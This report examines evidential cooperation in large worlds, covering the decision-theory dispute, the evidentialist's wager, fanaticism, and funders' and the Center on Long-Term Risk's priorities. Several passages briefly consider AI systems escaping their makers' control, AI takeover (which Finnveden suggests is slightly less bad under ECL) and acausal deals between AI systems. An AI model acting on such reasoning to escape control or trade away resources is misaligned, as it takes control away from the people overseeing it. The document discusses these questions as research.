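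## The 2017 paper on cooperation across the universe and the dispute over decision theory

A funder who did not fear acausal ideas might still have believed that the ideas rest on a mistake about rational choice. Most specialists in decision theory hold a view of Newcomb's problem that implies this. Whether their view justifies the neglect depends on how much it undermines the case for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and on how sure anyone can be that it is right.

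### The argument of the 2017 paper

Oesterheld begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting one another. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and answering D gives the player herself $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D. But a player is $5 richer if she answers D, whatever the others do. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should answer C if doing so raises the number of others she expects to answer C by more than 2.5, because each of them adds $2 to her winnings.

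Oesterheld argues that we are in a similar game with agents elsewhere in the universe. His argument has six premises:

1. The universe is so large that it contains a vast number of agents beyond our reach.
2. Some of them have different goals from ours but reason much as we do about whether to help others.
3. Some of them care about what happens in our part of the universe, and we care about what happens in theirs.
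4. Agents can sometimes do far more for other agents' goals than they give up on their own.
5. Our decision to help is evidence that these agents help too.
6. Evidence of this kind is a reason for action.

He concludes that we should help whenever other agents' goals gain much more than ours lose. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can accept the first five premises and reject only the sixth. She can agree that our helping would be good news about distant agents but deny that this gives us a reason to help, because our choice doesn't affect what they do.

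The fourth premise depends on diminishing returns. In Oesterheld's example, someone cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little of it is left. This person gives up a gain of 1 by their own standards to provide a gain of 100 by the standards of agents elsewhere.

The fifth premise is narrower than it looks. If we help because our decisions are correlated with others', that is no evidence of what agents will do if they have never considered such reasons or reject them. Agents also can't gain by exempting themselves. A player called Dennis might like the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but the same reasoning would lead a player called Dana to exempt Dana.

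CDT does allow some cooperation between copies. Suppose a player learns that someone will copy her tonight and that she and the copies will play Hofstadter's game tomorrow. If she can bind herself today to answer C, she should, because her commitment will physically cause the copies to answer C too. But a commitment made now cannot affect agents who already exist on the far side of the universe. Oesterheld thinks this argument supports only a weaker form of ECL, and only if quantum physics implies that the world keeps branching into many worlds.

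People who accept the sixth premise still disagree about what to do as they learn more. In one version of the game, a postal worker with an almost perfect record tells each player that 18 of the other 19 will answer D. Her own answer then gives her no more useful evidence about theirs, so EDT in its usual form recommends D. Every player hears something similar, and nearly all of them end up with very little. Oesterheld recommends acting as one would have committed to act before hearing the news, a policy called updatelessness. Its drawback is clearest in a bet on a coin toss. On tails, a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses her $100, and many people find it absurd to pay.

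Someone who accepts all of this still has to decide whom to help and how much. Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. Treutlein proves that they must do this to reach an outcome where no one could gain without someone else losing, but he warns that some simple ways of setting the weights leave certain agents worse off than they would be with no compromise. The agents must also arrive at compatible weights without talking to each other. Treutlein suggests a standard rule from bargaining theory that they might all settle on independently, but he shows that a subgroup can sometimes do better by abandoning the resulting deal.

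### How divided the experts are

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, the latest edition of a large poll of philosophers, show that of 1,071 people, 39% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, 31% favoured taking one, and 31% gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or said they did not know the problem well enough, so the problem is a specialist matter for many philosophers.

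Specialists lean much more heavily towards two boxes. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online analysis of the same survey, 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered would take both and 21% would take one. Two-boxers are a clear majority, but about ten people who have studied the question closely would take one box. The survey asked only about the boxes, and a philosopher might take one box without accepting that distant civilisations give anyone a reason to act.

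The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sets out the main case for CDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The agent can see what the boxes contain, and taking both guarantees her $1,000 more than taking one. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, but on this view that is because the predictor rewards people for being irrational. The same reasoning counts against ECL.

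Critics of EDT usually point to cases like the smoking lesion. Oesterheld discusses a variant in which chewing gum protects people against fatal throat abscesses, but a gene causes both the abscesses and the habit. In an imaginary study, 90% of chewers die of abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of non-chewers, so a simple version of EDT recommends giving up gum.

Oesterheld has two replies. The first is that the gene presumably works by giving people a desire for gum, and the people in the study had not read about the study. Someone who decides by reasoning from its results has a different explanation for her choice, so the choice reveals little about her genes. Similarly, a wet lawn is no evidence of rain to someone who knows that the sprinkler was on. The second is that the correlation in ECL comes from similar ways of deciding rather than a common cause such as a gene, so one can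 ignore the gene and still cooperate. Several decision theories do this, including a variant of CDT by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. So a person can call herself a causal decision theorist and still accept Oesterheld's conclusion.

Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends chewing the gum and cooperating, but in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that it sometimes recommends an option that is certain to turn out worse than another. He also argues that FDT fails to recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because a predictor can be accurate without modelling the agent's decision procedure.

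A deeper objection is that FDT may be incomplete. An agent who follows it must ask what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different output. But a procedure's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If a program returns "defect", asking what would follow if it returned "cooperate" is like asking what would follow if 7 were an even number. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the question has no useful answer. The theory's founders acknowledge this gap, and Kocurek examines it in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*.

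In October 2026, Jessica Taylor went further in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026), arguing that the gap in the theory is philosophical as well as technical. The title refers to a fable in which mice agree to hang a bell on the cat but none of them can do it. She thinks there are no facts about what would be true if a computation had a different result. Since FDT needs such facts, she concludes that the theory is ill-defined and that nobody can adequately formalise it. Not everyone shares her pessimism, since at least one earlier post, *operationalizing fdt*, had tried to define the missing operation.

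If Taylor is right, FDT cannot support ECL, but EDT still can. She limits her criticism to the specific proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares and exempts a version of EDT that assigns probabilities to logical facts. FDT requires an agent to work out what would happen if a computation had a different result, and Taylor thinks that question has no answer. An agent who follows EDT only has to estimate how likely other agents are to help, given that it does. That question has an answer, although nobody has a reliable method for estimating it.

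### A wager for people who doubt EDT

A funder who finds CDT more convincing can still doubt it. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right. Oesterheld and Treutlein are co-authors.

Their example replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease. One box holds a single dose. The other holds ten if a 99% reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under EDT, taking one box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves one more life. If the agent has 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, she should apparently take both boxes, since 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 is much less than 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

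But suppose that other agents face similar boxes, and that each is one percentage point more likely to take one box if she does. Under EDT, each of them adds a hundredth of 8.8 lives to the stakes of her choice. Under CDT they add nothing, because she cannot affect them. With 1,025 such agents the two sides are equal, and with more, the case for taking one box is stronger. The authors think there are probably far more. They cite an estimate that Earth alone could support 10^16 human lives in the future, and some of those people will presumably think about such problems as she does.

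The same method applies to ECL. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a donor gives up 1 unit of value by helping distant agents. Suppose also that, if EDT is right, her helping is evidence of benefits to her goals worth 100 units in total, for example because a million agents each become 0.01 percentage points more likely to provide a benefit of 1 unit. If she has 5% credence in EDT and 95% in CDT, her expected gain is 0.05 × (100 − 1) = 4.95 and her expected loss is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so helping is worth 4 units on balance. With these stakes, helping is worthwhile at any credence in EDT above 1%, and at her 5% credence it is worthwhile as long as the total benefit exceeds 20 units. A donor who matched her credences to the shares of decision theorists on each side would put about 21% on the one-boxing side.

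The calculation assumes that people should hedge between theories of rational choice, and MacAskill and colleagues defend this with further cases. In one, the first box is empty and the second may hold $1 million. Taking both boxes gains nothing under CDT and costs $980,000 on average under EDT, so even someone with 90% credence in CDT would surely take only the second box, just in case. In another, taking both boxes adds only a stick of gum, while a million doses of the cure depend on the prediction. Most people feel inclined to take only one box there. They also report an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher under EDT.

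Hedging has its own difficulty, which they acknowledge. An agent needs a rule to weigh two decision theories against each other, but she may be unsure about the rule too. Weighing the possible rules requires another rule, and so on without end. She could stop the regress by following whichever theory seems most likely to be right. A funder who did this with CDT could consistently ignore ECL, but she would also have to see no reason to prefer taking only the one box in Newcomb's problem, even when the other box is empty.

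The wager supports ECL less directly than it supports taking one box. In the medical example, every correlated agent who takes one box saves lives, as the altruist wants. In ECL, correlated agents who share our goals count against cooperating, so the benefit has to come from agents with other goals, and some researchers doubt that our decisions correlate with theirs enough to matter. Nobody therefore knows the figure that the 100 in the example stands for.

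### Objections to the wager

One objection is that the stakes under two decision theories may have no common scale. The same problem arises between moral theories. Nobody knows how many saved lives, as a consequentialist values them, would outweigh one broken promise, as a believer in strict duties values it. MacAskill and colleagues answer that CDT and EDT assign the same value to each outcome and differ only in which probabilities they use, so a life saved counts the same under both. This answer seems right for a donor who already knows what she values.

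The common scale does not favour EDT by definition, though a critic might object that it does because EDT will win whenever there are many correlated agents. The paper gives a counterexample. An altruist can take one or both of two boxes. One holds $10,000 for charity, and the other holds $20,000 if a predictor expected her to take only that box. Her evil twin, whose choice always matches hers, faces the same problem with half the money and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes her charity's work. The stakes are $10,000 under CDT, but the twin lowers the stakes under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800. The paper considers such cases rare, however, so in practice the number of agents would nearly always decide which theory wins.

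If the universe contains infinitely many copies of the agent, infinitely many people survive whether each copy saves ten lives or one, so the totals are equal. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing larger and larger regions around the agent. One option is better if it has a higher expected value in every region beyond some size. This restores the case for taking one box, but the stakes under EDT then grow without limit, so even the tiniest credence in EDT is enough to favor one box. Some readers will conclude that the wager is fanatical. The rule also conflicts with the principle that one world is better than another if it contains the same people and some are better off while none are worse off.

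Infinite worlds are a problem for ordinary charity too, because saving one life does not change an infinite total. A follower of CDT can avoid the problem by comparing only the finite part of the world that she affects, but a follower of EDT cannot, because her choice is evidence about infinitely many places. Infinity is therefore a special difficulty for the wager, and it is a fair reason for caution because no theory of infinite value is generally accepted.

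The last objection is that some distant agents may tend to do the opposite of what we do. Our helping would make them less likely to help, which might cancel out the extra help we expect from agents who choose as we do. Oesterheld finds this implausible. Learning that one agent had cooperated would normally make us expect slightly more cooperation from others, and evolution is unlikely to produce many minds that reason as we do and then reverse the answer. Three agents also cannot all be opposites of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A always does the same as C. Across a million agents, the average covariance between pairs, a measure of how far two choices vary together, can reach 0.25 but cannot fall below about −0.00000025.

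That limit applies to the average pair, so we could still be unusual. MacAskill and colleagues add that an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence. If opposed agents outnumbered similar ones, the stakes would still be higher under EDT than under CDT, but EDT would recommend taking both boxes. The wager therefore still works as a general argument for giving weight to EDT. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to help distant agents, because she needs to know whether similar or opposed agents are more numerous.

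### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's grants

Despite doubts about decision theory, large funders supported a group that worked on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2016 and $3.75 million over three years in 2017. The 2017 grant was about 34 times the $109,000 that donors have openly given for acausal research since 2018.

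Open Philanthropy published its reasons for both grants. In 2016 it had strong reservations about the institute's technical research, but thought its own assessment might be wrong. It also wanted more people and more approaches in AI safety, and credited the institute with raising concerns about advanced AI early. In 2017 it cited a leading machine learning researcher's very positive review of the institute's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. By then it had also made other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement. Acausal cooperation was not among its stated reasons.

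The grants show that a large funder could support unorthodox theoretical work despite serious doubts about it, but the same funder might still have declined to pay for research on ECL. Open Philanthropy gave the institute general support, and if the institute's research succeeded, the benefit would come through safer AI systems on Earth, which someone who accepts CDT can value as much as anyone else. Much of the expected benefit of ECL, however, disappears if CDT is right.

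Judged by the three questions, the dispute over decision theory is a serious objection to ECL but a poor explanation of what funders did. No public record shows a funder rejecting acausal work because it accepted CDT. Thomas Larsen's stated doubts about the 2025 appeal concerned the subject's difficulty and the chance of doing harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund treated the dispute as a research topic and paid Arif Ahmed to study EDT. Disbelief may still have kept other donors from considering the subject, which would leave no public record.

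Funders also accept disputed philosophy elsewhere. In the same PhilPapers survey, 31% of respondents favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, and the same share favoured taking one box. Yet donors who compare causes by their expected results rarely wait for philosophers to agree. Forethought's research on digital rights touches on another open question, which beings are conscious. When PhilPapers asked about this, 39% accepted or leaned towards including some future AI systems and 27% leaned against. A funder who supports such work needs a reason beyond philosophical disagreement to refuse acausal research, such as a belief that specialists in decision theory have come closer to settling their question.

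Someone certain of CDT has no reason to make sacrifices for distant agents. She might still want to know how AI systems will reason about them, because a system that gave away resources in a deal with them would have physical effects here. Someone merely inclined towards CDT has a reason to support cheap research before anyone makes large sacrifices. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a $5 book from the future that would settle the dispute, and with ten lives at stake, refusing to buy it would be reckless.

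Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969, and funding another defence of one-boxing would probably not change many minds. A donor might learn more from research on how strongly different agents' decisions correlate, since a low enough correlation would make ECL unimportant even to people who accept EDT.

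## Whether the argument rests on tiny probabilities

A donor who doubts several premises of the argument for ECL may suspect that, after she allows for every doubt, only a tiny chance of a vast benefit remains. Acting on it would then be fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any ordinary good. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on how Open Philanthropy should divide its money, has explained why she stopped following some arguments that raise the same worry.

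### Where Cotra stopped

In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from January 2021, Cotra compared following philosophy wherever it leads to riding "a train going to crazy town". An early stop is Nick Bostrom's astronomical waste argument. According to this argument, humanity may one day settle space and support far more people than could live on Earth, so a donor who wants as many good lives as possible should put almost everything into preventing extinction. Some of Cotra's colleagues got off before this stop and funded work on global health and farm animals, while others stayed on. Cotra was most committed to the argument before she studied the stops beyond it.

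One of these was the doomsday argument. Suppose a coin toss decided whether 10 people or 10 billion would exist, numbered from 1, and you learn that you are number 3. You would probably conclude that there are only 10. By the same reasoning, people who seem to live near the start of history should expect history to be short.

Another was the simulation argument. If a huge future civilisation spent even 0.1% of its resources on simulating periods like ours, almost everyone with experiences like ours would be living in a simulation. The future would then be worth at most 1,000 times as much as the present. Cotra did not think she could dismiss this as unlikely. If the future might hold 10^40 people, even a 1 in 10 million chance of such simulations would cut the ratio of the future's value to the present's from 10^40 to about 10 million. She also mentioned infinite ethics, which tries to compare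 outcomes in a universe with infinitely many people. She did not know whether adding up everyone's welfare could work in such a universe.

Cotra gave up the project without reaching firm conclusions. She still expected to spend most of her effort on extinction and similar risks, but she had more sympathy for people who had stopped following such arguments at an earlier point. She did not list ECL among the arguments, so her remark is not evidence of what she thought about it.

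She also wanted some people to go further than she had, and said she would be interested in funding them to think about the simulation argument. She called it perhaps the most neglected question of its kind relative to its importance, and knew of about two people working on it.

### How Open Philanthropy divided its money

At the time, Open Philanthropy split its giving between three worldviews, its term for broad combinations of values and beliefs about how to do good. One prioritized people alive now, another animals, and the third the long-term future.

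Dividing a budget among worldviews by credence limits how far enormous stakes can dominate. Suppose a foundation has 90% credence in a worldview on which a dollar does 1 unit of good, and 10% in one on which a dollar does a million units. If it compares expected value, the second worldview gets the whole budget, because it contributes 100,000 expected units per dollar and the first contributes 0.9. If it divides the money by credence, the second gets 10%, even if a dollar would do a trillion units of good.

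Cotra favoured combining these methods with what she called fairness agreements, which treat the worldviews as people who each hold a third of the money and strike a bargain before they know what the world is like. Those who care most about the long-term future would agree to give up money if the risk of extinction turned out to be negligible, in return for extra money if it turned out to be high. Cotra suggested that such bargains might govern about a quarter of the budget, though she found it hard to say how much the parties should know when they make them. The idea resembles the updateless policy that Oesterheld recommends for ECL, since both depend on what one would have agreed to before learning the relevant facts.

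By 2021 Open Philanthropy was moving towards 10 or 20 smaller categories of giving. Staff would estimate the cost-effectiveness of each, then consider whether it seemed strange, gave poor feedback, invited self-deception or felt like a "Pascal's mugging", the standard example of fanaticism. A category that did badly on these criteria would need a higher cost-effectiveness estimate to compensate. Acausal research would do very badly on feedback, because nobody will ever observe whether a distant civilisation cooperated.

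This counted against such work but did not rule out funding it. Cotra said that one should not follow such reasoning to its end with all of one's money, but would want to "put some of your capital behind that". Even a small share would have been a large increase. A foundation that gave away $100 million a year and put 1% of it into acausal research would spend $1 million a year, about nine times what donors have openly given to the subject since 2018. However, ECL is an argument about how to pursue one's goals rather than a separate worldview, so it would probably have had to compete with AI safety and pandemic prevention for the share given to long-term causes.

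### The mugging, and the case for paying

Yudkowsky invented Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom (2009) turned into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for the 10 livres in his wallet, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so he would give up one happy day for an average gain of 100. He admits he sees no flaw in the mathematics. If he had thought the chance was a million times smaller, the mugger could have promised a million times more happy days.

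Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, and there are reasons beyond intuition to agree. Someone who would hand it over can be exploited by anyone who claims the stakes are high enough. Their decisions would also depend on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the fanatical conclusion. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble offering it at that probability is better than the benefit. He imagines a donor who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives.

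In one of his arguments, someone starts with a guaranteed benefit and can repeatedly accept a 1% cut in her chance of winning in return for a prize ten times as large. Each trade looks attractive on its own, but after 459 trades her chance of winning is below 1 in 100, and after 2,300 it is below 1 in 10 billion. To avoid the fanatical conclusion, she has to refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

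A second argument is aimed at one way of avoiding fanaticism, which is to let extra value count for less as the world's total grows. On that view, whether a donor should take a gamble today can depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, even though the donor can't affect that number. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends this argument against later critics. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can avoid fanaticism in every case while holding three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse. He grants that a positive case for even a weak version of fanaticism needs more contentious assumptions.

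Wilkinson also argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. This weakens the intuition against paying the mugger, though people who misjudge small risks may still be right not to pay him. Both sides' answers have serious drawbacks, so an argument that doesn't rely on such tiny probabilities is safer.

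### Four credences

We can check whether ECL depends on tiny probabilities by multiplying rough credences. The figures below are invented, and each applies only if the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Sympathetic donor | Sceptical donor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universe is large enough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| A non-causal decision theory is right | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Decisions correlate strongly enough | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 |
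| ECL changes which action is best | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| All four | 0.0096 | 0.000005 | 1,920 |

The sympathetic donor's final figure is about 1 in 100, and the sceptic's is 1 in 200,000. Correlation and the effect on action account for a factor of 300 in the gap between the two figures, while cosmology and decision theory together account for only 6.4. The sympathetic donor's doubt that ECL would change the best action lowers her figure the most. Without it, her figure would be nearly 1 in 10.

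Even the sceptic's probability is far higher than the one in Pascal's mugging. To get down to 1 in 10 quadrillion, she would have to give each of the four claims a probability of 1 in 10,000. Few people who have studied Newcomb's problem could justify that much confidence in causal decision theory (CDT), because specialists are so divided.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step has weaknesses. Anyone can lower the product by splitting the argument into more steps and giving each a probability below 1. People are also bad at telling a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance, so the sceptic's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

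Supporters of ECL reply similarly to the charge of fanaticism. They say that neither of ECL's main assumptions, that the universe is large and that there are non-causal reasons for action, is very unlikely. But they accept that the charge applies to someone who is almost certain of CDT and follows ECL only because of MacAskill and colleagues' wager.

### Many weak correlations

The chance that a donor's decision correlates with at least one distant agent's need not be small, even if the chance is small for each agent. Weak correlation with any one agent is therefore not enough to show that ECL is fanatical, though a donor who accepts these credences may still think it is for that reason.

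Suppose there are a million agents, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance that its decision is correlated with ours. The expected number of correlated agents is 1,000, and the true number is almost certainly between 850 and 1,150. Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all million decisions are correlated with ours, and otherwise none are. The expected number is still 1,000, but the true number is likely zero, and only this second case resembles Pascal's mugging.

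ECL involves both kinds of uncertainty. Differences between individual agents average out over a large population, but the credences in the table mostly concern questions with one answer for everyone. If CDT is right, for example, adding another billion agents doesn't help. Appealing to the large number of agents therefore answers the worry about weak individual links but doesn't change the 1 in 100 probability.

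### Risk aversion in a large world

A cautious donor might still prefer a guaranteed benefit on Earth to a gamble with a higher average benefit. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that she cannot consistently be so cautious about moral choices if she accepts evidential decision theory (EDT).

His argument starts with a choice between saving one person for certain and taking a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves about 1.03 lives on average, but a risk-averse person may reasonably choose the certain rescue. Suppose a million people face the same choice and their gambles are independent. If they all choose the certain rescue, they save a million lives. If they all gamble, they save about 1,027,000 on average, and the chance that they save fewer than a million is below 1 in 100,000. Even a very cautious person would probably want them to gamble.

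Under EDT, the donor's choice to gamble is evidence that more people like her elsewhere gamble too, so she is in effect choosing a policy for a huge group. Across that group, good and bad luck nearly cancel out. If distant lives matter as much as nearby ones, the better policy is almost always the one that saves more lives on average.

Someone with a strong enough aversion to risk can still prefer the safe option if the number of such people is finite, but Wilkinson argues that with infinitely many, the gamble with the higher average is certain to turn out better overall. The donor doesn't have to be sure that the universe is infinite, because to keep choosing the safe option she would have to deny that a substantial chance of an infinitely better outcome outweighs a finite gain.

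The argument is weaker where everyone's gamble depends on the same fact. Wilkinson allows for some dependence between gambles, provided that it fades as agents get further apart, and he thinks it does. But some facts are the same everywhere. Suppose a million civilisations use the same method to make their AI systems safe, and each has an independent 1% chance of success. About 10,000 will succeed. If instead the method works either everywhere or nowhere, with a 1% chance that it works, there is a 99% chance that all million fail, and having more civilisations would not reduce that risk. Similar agents may also share biases and make the same mistakes.

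A follower of EDT therefore can't reject ECL merely because she dislikes gambling with individual outcomes. But Wilkinson's result supports ECL only for people who already accept EDT. He points out that someone who finds it absurd to ignore risk in moral choices could instead take the result as a reason to doubt EDT.

### The comparison with work on extinction

ECL's strangeness is a poor guide to its probability, since quantum mechanics is also strange and is very well supported. Enormous stakes don't make an argument unsound either, as the case for preventing nuclear war shows. An argument becomes fanatical when its probability is so small that only enormous stakes could justify acting on it. A donor who assigns ECL a probability of 1 in 100 needs a benefit just over 100 times as large as her sacrifice to justify making it, while a donor who assigns it 1 in 200,000 needs one more than 200,000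 times as large. If the second donor made large sacrifices anyway, she could be accused of fanaticism.

Work on extinction also involves small probabilities. If $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, a $100,000 grant has about a 1 in a million chance of making the difference. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares the case for such causes to the case for voting, where one person also has little chance of changing the result. If $100,000 of acausal research had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the better action, the sympathetic donor's overall figure would be about 1 in 100,000, ten times that of the safety grant. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a funder cannot simply assume extinction work has the larger chance of success.

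A better reason to prefer AI safety is that ten thousand grants for it would together make a real difference to the risk, whereas the same number for acausal research could not make causal decision theory false. Preventing extinction also helps people alive today, whatever one thinks about the distant future. AI safety has less of an advantage for a donor who cares about extinction only because of the size of that future. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer by appealing to the tiny but realistic chance that everyday actions affect humanity's future.

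The evidence that this worry influenced funders is better than the evidence about dangerous ideas or CDT. Open Philanthropy openly counted resemblance to a Pascal's mugging against a category of grants. But Cotra described a general practice and mentioned no acausal proposal that had failed because of it. She also said that Open Philanthropy had wrestled with whether a worldview with only 1% credence should get all the money if its stakes were high enough, so it was willing to consider a 1% chance. Thomas Larsen's worry that the 2025 project would make no progress was an ordinary doubt about research, not a belief that its chance of success was tiny.

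Fear of fanaticism is a good reason not to give up large resources for distant agents or base a whole budget on one argument. But it is a weak reason to refuse a modest research grant, which risks little and might show whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 200,000 is closer to the truth. The last of the four credences may be the easiest to investigate, because a researcher can ask what a person who accepted ECL would do differently.

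## The Center on Long-Term Risk's change of priorities and the doubt that the theory guides action

ECL matters to a funder only if accepting it would change what someone does. Several people who take the theory seriously doubt that it would, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the original paper, now concentrates on other subjects.

### How the Center's work moved away from ECL

The Foundational Research Institute, where Oesterheld wrote his 2017 paper, later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The center now says on its page listing work about ECL, without giving a reason, that the subject "is not currently one of our research priorities".

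The institute belonged to a charity called the Effective Altruism Foundation, whose annual plans show the emphasis shifting. In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2017) described its research as work on s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Our plans for 2019* (2018), it promised more research on decision theory and bargaining, including which decision theory different AI designs implicitly follow. For 2020, the foundation planned to pursue a research agenda called "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence". The agenda had a section on acausal reasoning, but most of it dealt with AI systems that can affect one another directly.

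The Center on Long-Term Risk's list of ECL work has no entries for 2019 to 2022. It has nine for 2023, but one is Treutlein's paper, first written in 2018, and Lukas Finnveden wrote most of the others for his own blog while working at Open Philanthropy. The Center still used the theory that year, arguing in an appeal to donors that ECL makes it much more important for AI systems to cooperate well with agents whose values differ from theirs. ECL had become an extra reason to support work that the Center was already doing.

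The Center on Long-Term Risk now describes its focus on its *About us* page as harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. Its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025. Most of the expansion it planned for 2026 concerned the characters that language models adopt. These changes could have many explanations, so they don't show why the Center stopped prioritizing ECL. Nor did it drop acausal questions altogether, since its staff were still writing up work on acausal trade between AI systems in 2025.

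### What ECL was supposed to change

In 2023, Finnveden listed every implication of ECL that he considered plausibly important, and he warned that the list was speculative. Some items concern how future AI systems will handle ECL. The rest follow from giving more weight to the values of other people, aliens, and AI systems elsewhere that escaped their makers' control.

ECL makes extinction from causes other than AI look slightly less bad, because alien civilisations might eventually settle some of the space we would have used, and ECL gives us a reason to value what they would do there. Suppose aliens would take half of that space, and under ECL we should value their use of it 40% as much as our own. Their settlement would then recover 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the value, and 80% would still be lost. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL gave the values of random aliens more than half the weight of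 ours. If the weight is no more than half, at least half the value would be lost even if aliens took all the space. A similar argument makes a takeover by AI look slightly less bad, because the AI would satisfy values that some distant AI systems share. The two adjustments partly cancel, and a donor choosing between the two risks would have little reason to change her mind.

Another item could matter more. Some people think a good future has to get many specifically human things right, while suffering is bad in almost any form. If they are correct, far more agents across the universe share their concern about suffering than their idea of a good future. In Finnveden's example, ten times as many agents share the concern, but their decisions correlate with ours half as strongly on average. Work to reduce suffering then becomes 10 ÷ 2 = 5 times as valuable as it seemed. A donor who had split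 her money evenly between the two causes might move most of it to reducing suffering. But if the average correlation were a tenth as strong, the multiplier would be 1 and she should change nothing.

Finnveden also estimates that ECL could make it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to ensure that an AI system with the wrong goals would at least treat alien civilisations well. That is a significant change for anyone doing such work, though the range is wide.

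Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) recommends encouraging ECL for a different reason. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as some good they all care about. Acting alone, each fills her galaxy with simulations. If everyone switched to the shared good, there would be a million times as much of it as one galaxy could provide, and each person would be a thousand times better off. But each would rather keep her simulations while the others switched.

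Governments usually solve this problem with taxes. ECL might solve it without them, because a person who keeps her galaxy for herself learns that similar agents elsewhere probably do the same. Even a dictator who owned everything within reach would have a reason to contribute to the shared good. The strength of that reason depends on the ratio of correlated agents who share her wider values to those who share her private ones. If a million share the wider values and 100 share the private ones, the ratio is 10,000, which is enough to outweigh her valuing simulations a thousand times more than the shared good. If 10,000 share the private ones, the ratio is only 100, and she should keep the simulations.

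Forethought's writers disagree about the size of this ratio because they disagree about how strongly agents' values correlate with how they make decisions. They also point out that many people today seem to give a fixed share of their money to moral causes, regardless of how much good it would do. Even an enormous multiplier would not change how much these people give.

### What a compromise requires

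Treutlein's model shows why such estimates are so hard to improve. He divides agents into types, each with its own values and resources. In a large population, an agent's direct contribution to its own goals is negligible compared with what all the other agents contribute to those goals. Whether a compromise is worth joining therefore depends on how common we believe each type is and how much each would contribute.

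Suppose we believe that 60% of the relevant agents share our goals, 30% have goal B and 10% have goal C. A compromise would set our goals back 1 unit for each agent like us that joined, but advance them 1.5 units for each B agent and 3 for each C agent. Per agent, we would expect to gain 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75 and lose 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so we should join. But if the first two shares shift by ten percentage points, to 70% and 20%, the gain is 0.6 and the loss is 0.7, so we should not join, and nobody can check which estimate is right.

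The contributions are no easier to estimate than the shares. What a B agent would give us depends on what it owns, how quickly its returns diminish, and what it believes, because agents who think our goals are rare will give them little weight in any compromise. Treutlein models uncertainty about other agents by assuming that everyone starts from the same prior beliefs and updates them on learning their own type. He calls that assumption unrealistic for people reasoning about ECL.

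The rate at which returns diminish alone makes a large difference to the gains. If value grows with the logarithm of spending and each side has a billion units of resources, Treutlein's formula gives a gain of 93% when each side expects half of the others to hold the other goal, 30% when it expects a quarter, and 9% when it expects a tenth. The corresponding gains in the square-root example were 41%, about 5% and under 1%.

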